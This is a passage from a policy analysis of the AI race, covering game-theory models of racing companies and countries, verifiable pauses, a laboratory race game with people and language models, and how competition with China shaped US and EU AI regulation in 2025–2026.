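If one of the three companies alone cuts its research share to 0.06 per cent, the other two also slow down, from 50 to 35 per cent, because each now faces only one serious competitor and has slightly less to gain from hurrying. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. A milder cut, to 10 per cent, lowers the risk only to 68 per cent.

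The direction of this response is less certain than it looks. Near the starting point, rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the companies' other potential gains, and speed up if it is small. Gan's assumptions are exactly at the boundary between the two cases.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about restraint. In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. If one company can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down as well, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The commitment must be hard for the company to drop once it starts to lose. Embedded evaluators who report any change of course might do more to make such a commitment believable than an essay by the chief executive would.

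Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that with enough competitors, companies keep racing even when they expect AGI to leave them worse off. A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so each may as well try to win. This is one explanation for why executives warn about AI and ask for rules that bind everyone, yet keep building it.

The White House Accord requires controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's condition, N, r, κ and π all stay the same, so the companies still spend half their compute on capability research. Audits might lead them to do more safety work. If all three companies raised their safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. They would undo part of the benefit by racing faster, because faster research would now be less dangerous. Under a common rule on research, the same safety share would cut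 the risk to about 4 per cent.

In that example, the racing companies spend the other 75 per cent of their compute on capability research and have none left for customers. No real company would do this, so the calculation probably exaggerates how much of the benefit they would undo. Gan also does not model the audits. An auditor who made a company fix a fault before it continued training would slow that company down, but the Accord does not require companies to stop when an auditor finds a fault. If the Accord's four layers of control became law, they would be compulsory, but each company could still choose its own speed.

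### From companies to countries

These models do not automatically apply to the United States and China. The US government can impose a common rule on three American companies, but nobody can impose one on both countries. A government may care less than a company about a month's delay in profits and more about military defeat. It can also restrict a rival's access to chips or attack its data centres, which companies cannot do. Gan's formula is for identical companies that are level with each other, whereas China is behind and has much less compute.

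The formula still shows which quantities would need to be estimated. With two countries, Gan's values of r and κ, and a prize worth 90 per cent of everything at stake, a country would accept another month only if V were at least 7.25 per cent. That is close to the figure for companies, but κ could be very different for countries, depending on whether a small lead in AI can be decisive.

A second paper, Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a foreign rival that starts six months behind and never slows down. The common rule that was best for companies on their own would let this rival overtake them in about 14 months. If the leading country has to stay in front, the best constant share for capability research rises from 0.06 to 2.5 per cent. The chance of a catastrophe anywhere is then 57 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if both countries race.

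Some domestic rules are worse than no rule. A monthly limit on risk, like the one in the AI Futures Project's example, cuts the leader's own risk from 75 to 65 per cent if there is no rival, but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 per cent if a rival is racing. Requiring companies to do research with older models raises the global risk to 87 per cent. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when models are most dangerous, and give a rival with weaker safety research time to build equally powerful models. A rule that allowed 5 per cent of compute for capability research and reserved 25 per cent for safety would spread the delay more evenly and cut the global risk to 41 per cent.

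These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes, perhaps because its AI can defend against the other's. If the danger lasts until the rival finishes too, the global risk is 99 per cent in a race and 86 per cent under the rule that does best here. The simulation also assumes that the rival races at full speed whatever the leader does, so it cannot test whether one country's restraint would encourage the other's.

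If every company published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and in Gan's company model they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. But publication would also speed up foreign developers, who would read the same findings, so a government worried about China might prefer secrecy.

### When a moratorium serves a country's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a model of two states to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a country's own interest. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition. Each state either races or pauses. A state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time, while one that pauses and wins never does. Winning safely is worth 1. In the harshest version, losing safely is worth nothing and a catastrophe means a loss of C for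 both states.

Suppose the two states are level. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, for a payoff of 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses wins about 82 per cent of the time but then runs the 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, so pausing is the better choice once C reaches about 1.6. If the other state is already racing, pausing cuts the chance of winning to 18 per cent and lowers the risk of catastrophe only slightly, because the other state will probably win and run the risk anyway. A state then pauses only if C is at least 8.9, meaning that it considers a catastrophe almost nine times as bad as victory is good.

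The formulas also give the values of C at which each state pauses when one has a lead.

| Value of C needed for a pause | States level | Leader wins 73 per cent of the time if both pause | Leader wins 88 per cent of the time if both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, if the follower pauses | 1.6 | 0.4 | Any value |
| Leader, if the follower races | 8.9 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Follower, if the leader pauses | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
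| Follower, if the leader races | 8.9 | 13.4 | 16.4 |

A larger lead makes the leader more cautious and the follower less cautious. If C is 2 and the leader is far ahead, as in the last column, the leader pauses and the follower races to catch up, which is what opponents of restraint fear. Pausing is still the leader's best choice, because the leader keeps about a 62 per cent chance of winning and avoids the risk of destroying itself.

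When the states are level and C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it expects the other to pause and race if it expects the other to race. Fudenberg and Koh found a similar middle range for companies. An agreement with inspections is most useful in this range, because it can change what each side expects without changing what it wants. More uncertainty about the race also lets states pause at lower values of C, because cutting corners brings a less reliable advantage. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

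Even when both states "pause" in the paper, one still wins and safely gets all the benefits of superintelligence. This is closer to two careful projects than to a moratorium, and it makes joint restraint look more attractive than a moratorium might. A government that expected a moratorium to deny it the technology for decades would have less reason to agree to one.

Leaders' behaviour depends on what they believe the value of C to be. Roussel and colleagues think this perceived value is rising, and cite experts' open letters, American polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. These show that experts and voters have become more worried, but they are weaker evidence about the people who would order a pause. Trump's dismissal of the existential threat, for example, suggests that he believes C is low.

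Tan's *The Suicide Region* offers a gloomier model of why the United States and China are investing faster despite admitting the danger. Uncertainty normally gives an investor a reason to wait, but waiting does not protect a country from a catastrophe its rival may cause. The danger therefore gives it little reason to hold back, while the fear of being second pushes it to invest faster. Roussel's level states face the same problem when each expects the other to race, which is why C has to be so high before one of them pauses alone.

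### A pause that two countries can check

In the paper on countries, Gan also examines when an agreement to pause would hold. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other waits, the one that advances gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without inspections, each country does better by advancing, whether or not the other pauses, so both race.

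Inspections change this if the country that finds cheating can restart its own programme in time. A country caught cheating falls back to 1.0, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 per cent. This surprisingly low threshold supports Katzke and Futerman's view that inspections need not be perfect. A 32 per cent chance only removes the incentive to cheat, though, and a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

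Each country must also be willing to pay for the inspections. In Gan's model, an agreement is stable only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. That gain is 1.5 (2.5 minus 1.0). At the price Gan assumes, this pays for enough monitoring to detect a secret programme about once every 18 months on average. To have a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat at that rate, inspectors need about 6.9 months before the cheat catches up with the leader.

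Both countries keep acquiring compute during a pause, so a follower that breaks the agreement later needs less time to catch up. It needs 12 months if it breaks the agreement on the first day, 8.6 months after a year, and 5.7 months after two years. The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 19, and from then on the necessary inspections cost more than the agreement is worth. Halving the price of monitoring keeps the agreement going until about month 32, while doubling the price prevents it from ever starting.

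Requiring both countries to do the same safety research also extends the agreement, to about month 26, because it makes cooperation more valuable. Slowing the growth in compute would also make it last longer. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last only until month 11. This is a reason for a treaty to limit chips as well as training, as some of the draft treaties do.

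In this model, American export controls both help and hinder an agreement. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could begin under the model's assumptions. Limiting China's chips therefore gives inspectors more time. But if the leader expects to win most of the control in an open race, the follower gains less from an agreement that preserves the leader's advantage. When the leader's expected share of control rises from 50 to 60 per cent, the agreement ends in month 3 instead of month 19.

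The dates depend heavily on payoffs that Gan admits no evidence can settle. They also assume that a government will restart its programme when it discovers cheating. A government that considers a race nearly suicidal may not do so, which means the fear that makes it want an agreement can also weaken that agreement. When Gan sets the race's chance of catastrophe at 80 per cent, the threat to restart is not believable for the first six months, and the agreement can hold only between months 6 and 10.

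### People and language models in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants, who played a race game in pairs. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each round.

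*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the game with language models, describes the payoffs. A player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 if the other chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. A player who chose Safe earned 1 if the other also chose Safe and 0.6 if the other chose Unsafe. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, or shared it in a tie. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The loser always kept their earnings.

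In a nine-round game, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 each. A player who always chooses Unsafe against a safe opponent can expect about 109 if the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 49 if it is 60 per cent and 12 if it is 90 per cent. Against a safe opponent, always choosing Unsafe therefore earns more than always choosing Safe only in the 10 per cent group. Against an opponent who always chooses Unsafe, though, it earns slightly more even at 90 per cent.

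Participants often chose Unsafe in all three groups. The results did not support either of the two hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People at 90 per cent risk were no more careful than people at 60 per cent, and people who were risk-averse in a separate test did not choose Unsafe less often than others.

The clearest other pattern was that players responded to each other. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were almost twice as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead.

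The evidence for this effect of falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about 20–25% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result barely reached statistical significance in one of the two main versions of the analysis and missed it in the other. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their hypotheses had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

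Pham and colleagues ran the game with seven language models and extended it to races of up to five players. They found no common response to falling behind. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play reacted differently to their position in the race, and in larger groups their reactions also varied with the personality the researchers assigned them. Adding players did not steadily increase unsafe play, contrary to what one would expect from the simplest race models.

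They also checked whether the models understood the game. Some could repeat the rules but failed to keep track of the score or calculate what a choice was worth, and relabelling the two choices could change how a model played. A language model's behaviour in this game is therefore poor evidence of how people would behave, let alone governments. Its behaviour may matter more directly if governments and companies start asking such models for strategic advice, since the wording of the question could affect the answer.

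### What a laboratory game can show about governments

An experiment can test whether a proposed mechanism affects people at all. If players had ignored their opponents' choices even in a simple game with clear payoffs, it would be harder to believe that one side's restraint encourages the other's. Players appeared to react, which is mildly encouraging for supporters of a joint slowdown. It should also worry opponents of unilateral restraint, because a player who copies safe choices may copy unsafe ones too. The result does not prove that one player's choice caused the other's, since the researchers did not randomly assign who would choose Unsafe.

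The game can't show how strongly a government would respond. Its players were individuals making quick decisions for small stakes, and they saw each other's choices after every round. A government takes months to decide, has to satisfy its army, companies and voters, and may not know what a foreign laboratory is doing. Officials may be more careful than the players because so much more is at stake, or less careful because they fear being blamed for losing.

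The game also leaves out shared danger, the main feature of the catastrophes in this debate. An unsafe player could ruin only themselves, whereas losing control of a powerful AI could harm both countries. The experiment therefore resembles a company rushing out a faulty product more than a race for superintelligence. Researchers could test whether shared danger makes people hold back by running the same game with a setback that wipes out both players' earnings. Roussel's model predicts restraint when the danger is great enough, but players might race anyway because their opponent could ruin them both.

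## How competition between countries changes the rules

In the game-theory models and the laboratory game, players choose how careful to be under fixed rules. Governments can change the rules, and if they fear a rival, they may weaken one before anyone has measured the harm from doing so. American and European politicians tried to weaken or delay several AI rules in 2025 and 2026, often citing foreign competition as a reason. It was rarely the only reason, and competition sometimes led to stricter control.

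### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped US states from regulating AI for ten years. Abiri writes that supporters warned the United States would lose the AI race to China without this moratorium. Senator Ted Cruz said that month that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

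The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Amodei had opposed it because it would have blocked state rules without creating a federal one. In a later statement for Anthropic, he also rejected the argument about China, writing that selling China advanced chips threatened the American lead far more than a state law for the largest companies did. The appeal to competition did not change the rules in this case, and California and New York remained free to pass and enforce their frontier laws.

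### The order against state laws

Trump returned to the subject on 11 December 2025 with an executive order, and competition was its main stated reason. In the text, which the Federal Register published, Trump described the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on pressure:

- The Justice Department had to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
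- The Commerce Department had to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by March 2026.
- States on the list would lose some federal broadband money. Agencies were also to consider withholding other grants unless a state agreed not to enforce its AI law while it received the money.
- Two federal commissions had to work on standards or policies that could override state laws.

The order had its clearest effect in Colorado, whose 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination was due to take effect in June 2026. Musk's xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. The department argued mainly that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, but added that it "jeopardizes the United States' position as the global AI leader" (Mekelburg, 2026, *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law*). In public, an assistant attorney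 general instead attacked "woke DEI ideology", a reference to diversity policies, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Colorado's governor signed a much weaker law that mainly requires companies to give people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuit probably added to the pressure for change, but legislators had already amended the original law once, and local businesses disliked it too.

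Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, has otherwise made little progress. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. By 29 November neither the commission's theory nor the task force had led to a court ruling that settled the question, and Congress had passed no statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

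The proposals in Congress have become milder. A draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to accept outside audits and report serious incidents, and would stop states from adding duties for developers on the same subjects. Trahan now wants "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law that protects people better than the federal one, though someone would have to decide which laws do.

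Obernolte presents the bill as a way to ensure that the United States "remains the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A year earlier, supporters of the moratorium had cited the same goal in arguing against regulation. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves the prospects of Trahan's version.

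### From 90 days to 30

The executive order that Trump cancelled on 21 May 2026 is the clearest case of competition weakening a rule, because he gave competition as the reason. *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump said the country had "a very substantial lead on AI" and that the order "could have been a blocker". The White House had invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch him sign it. According to Lawfare, officials called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

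Worries in the banking industry about the most powerful models had helped prompt the order, according to Fortune (2026), and those worries remained. On 2 June Trump signed the version that asks for 30 days of early access instead of 90. The country lost 60 days of possible testing, though companies could have refused it. The loss matters mainly for tests of how groups of agents behave, which take weeks.

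Chinese leaders have tended to tighten control when they felt ahead, whereas Trump treated being ahead as a reason not to risk a new rule. Two months after Kimi K3 appeared, the White House obtained the Accord's safety promises from six companies, so Washington did not simply loosen its rules when the lead shrank.

### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The European Union delayed part of its AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. As The National Law Review reported that month, the amendments postponed the duties for high-risk AI from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

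Competition was one of the stated reasons for postponing duties under the EU's AI Act. In April 2025 the European Commission had published a plan to make Europe a global leader in AI, and had asked companies how it could reduce the burden of the Act, especially on smaller ones. Another reason was that Europe's standards bodies were late with the technical standards companies would use to comply, so even a government with no foreign rivals might have postponed the duties.

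The same amendments banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, starting on 2 December 2026. European legislators delayed paperwork for thousands of employers and hospitals, but they still added this ban because the harm had obvious victims and no one could plausibly argue that banning it would weaken Europe's position in AI.

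Minnesota passed a similar ban, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, and xAI sued to block it on free speech grounds. The Justice Department backed xAI's challenge in August (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September a judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, and xAI appealed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The administration justified its campaign against state laws by the need to win a race with China, but it is hard to see how this ban could affect that competition.

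### Abiri's argument

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri calls the willingness to give up safety rules for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters believe that gaining a month matters more to national security than any risk that oversight could reduce. In Abiri's view, each country that acts on this belief gains an advantage that its rivals soon match, and all of them are left with powerful AI that nobody properly controls. The paper's title refers to mutually assured destruction, the Cold War idea that a nuclear war would destroy both sides.

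Abiri rejects the three assumptions that the sacrifice depends on: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow companies down enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first adds more security than hurried development takes away.

On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. American companies attracted $109 billion in private investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion for Chinese ones. Abiri concludes that money and chips do not produce a lasting advantage.

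The figures show that rivals soon match any particular model, but by then the leader has usually released a better one. That fits Epoch AI's finding that every frontier model since 2023 was American. Fast copying makes a permanent lead unlikely, but it also weakens Abiri's case in one respect, because a leader that slows down alone will soon lose its lead.

**Rules that slow companies down.** Abiri argues that good regulation often saves time, but most of the evidence comes from other industries. Britain's financial regulator cut the time to authorise a product by 40 per cent with a "sandbox", where firms can test new products under supervision. This shows that a special procedure can be faster than the normal one, but it doesn't show that firms move faster with rules than without them. After a 1992 law changed how the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, its median review time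 fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. Even a ten-month review would take longer than the American lead in AI.

Some of the evidence about AI is weak too. Abiri introduces a survey as early data on AI regulation, but it asked investors about digital assets. Abiri also writes that most leading Chinese models cleared their filings within weeks, but reports that Baidu's chatbot waited about six months. Abiri is right that the design of a rule matters more than whether it exists. The estimates for testing and audits support this, but a badly designed review could still cause a country to lose its lead.

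Abiri's case is strongest on security. Abiri expects a lack of rules to lead to more cyberattacks and automated disinformation in the near term, then help for people who want to make biological weapons, and eventually AI systems that escape human control. A lead in AI doesn't protect a country from any of these if others can soon match it. For example, Z.ai's downloadable hacking model came out only five months after Mythos Preview.

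But American rules would not have stopped Z.ai from releasing that model. They can stop American companies from being the first to create a danger, and they can give defenders time to prepare. Preventing a danger entirely requires rules in every country that can create it.

This leaves two possible versions of Abiri's argument. In the weaker one, everyone is worse off if all countries deregulate, but each still gains by doing so alone. That would justify an agreement between countries, but not one country keeping its rules on its own. Abiri makes the stronger claim that deregulation harms the country that does it, whatever its rivals do. This is plausible for rules that prevent a company from losing control of its own AI, because the first victims might be in that country, but much less plausible for rules that mainly delay a useful product.

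The deregulation may also have been only partly mutual. Abiri cites the softer 2023 rules on generative AI as the main Chinese example, but concedes that Beijing's loosening has been narrower than Washington's and has left its controls on content in place.

### When a large market exports its rules

Rules can spread between countries as well as disappear. One way they spread is the "Brussels effect", which Anu Bradford named in 2012. If the EU sets a strict rule, a foreign company may follow it everywhere, even though no other government requires it to. For this to happen, Bradford says, the market must be too valuable to leave, its regulators must be able and willing to set and enforce strict rules, the rules must protect people who will not move away (such as consumers), and making one product for the whole world must be cheaper than making a separate one for Europe.

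Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. In May 2023 Altman suggested that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but OpenAI stayed and later signed the code of practice. Training a separate frontier model for Europe would also be very expensive. If a company satisfies the Commission by testing a model for dangerous abilities, its American users get the tested model too.

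The last condition often fails for features and release dates, because a company can withhold a product from Europe. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features from the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, and they reached European iPhones only in April 2025. In July 2024 Meta withheld a model that could interpret images from Europe, saying that European regulation was unpredictable. Users elsewhere got both products unchanged.

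These companies blamed competition and privacy rules more than the AI Act. They also had a reason to publicize the delays, since disappointed customers might press the EU to relax its rules. But the delays were real, and they suggest that European rules on how a company trains and tests a model are more likely to spread than rules on what it may offer users.

### How companies use the argument

AI companies were citing competition with China well before ChatGPT. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

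The argument has since become part of organised campaigns. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year, the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million. It supports candidates who favour the industry and opposes policies that it thinks would help China gain AI superiority. It is unclear how much of that money pays for the argument about China.

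The article discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has also funded research groups that helped shape the Biden administration's chip controls. It treats both sides alike on this point, since it describes supporters of those controls using the race argument too.

The campaigns have had mixed results. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but mainly objected that it singled out large models whether or not companies used them in risky ways. The moratorium lost by 98 votes.

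OpenAI changed what it asked of the federal government between 2025 and 2026. In March 2025 it sent the White House proposals that mentioned China more than 30 times. It asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government and warned that a patchwork of state laws could undermine American leadership. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the day Trump signed the testing order, the company asked Congress to make federal testing compulsory for the most capable models.

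But OpenAI did not want the testers to be able to block a release, and it wanted permission to go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. It also still wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier safety, though its reasons had changed from protecting the American lead to replacing those laws with a stronger national one.

### Whether self-interest makes the argument wrong

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. He had an obvious interest in avoiding regulation, but Chinese companies did dominate that market within a few years. He was not necessarily right about the cause, because China's police bought facial recognition on a scale that no American customer matched, and lighter American rules would not have changed that demand.

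People who want to slow down are also accused of self-interest, as Amodei has been. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration used that term for the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption, meaning that they were trying to keep competitors out. Dismissing arguments because they serve the speaker's interests would rule out nearly everything any AI company has said about regulation.

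A company is more likely to believe its own argument about competition with China if it sticks to that argument when doing so costs money. Anthropic says it gave up significant revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control, which is some evidence that it means what it says about China. Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world, a position that has never required it to give up a sale. But a sincere company can be mistaken, and Nvidia could be right, so their arguments have to be judged on the evidence about chips and costs.

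### When rivalry brings more control

Fear of China has also led Washington to control AI companies more closely. In 2021 a government commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration introduced its chip controls in October 2022. These controls have cost American companies far more than any safety law has. Abiri cites a forecast by Nvidia that new restrictions in 2025 would cost it $8 billion in sales in one quarter.

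The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models had a similar motive. Competition therefore tends to weaken general rules about what companies do at home but strengthen controls on what they sell abroad and who may use it.

The government also reviews new models under a framework it had not published by September. An ethics watchdog has sued the administration for information about what the group calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier AI, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.
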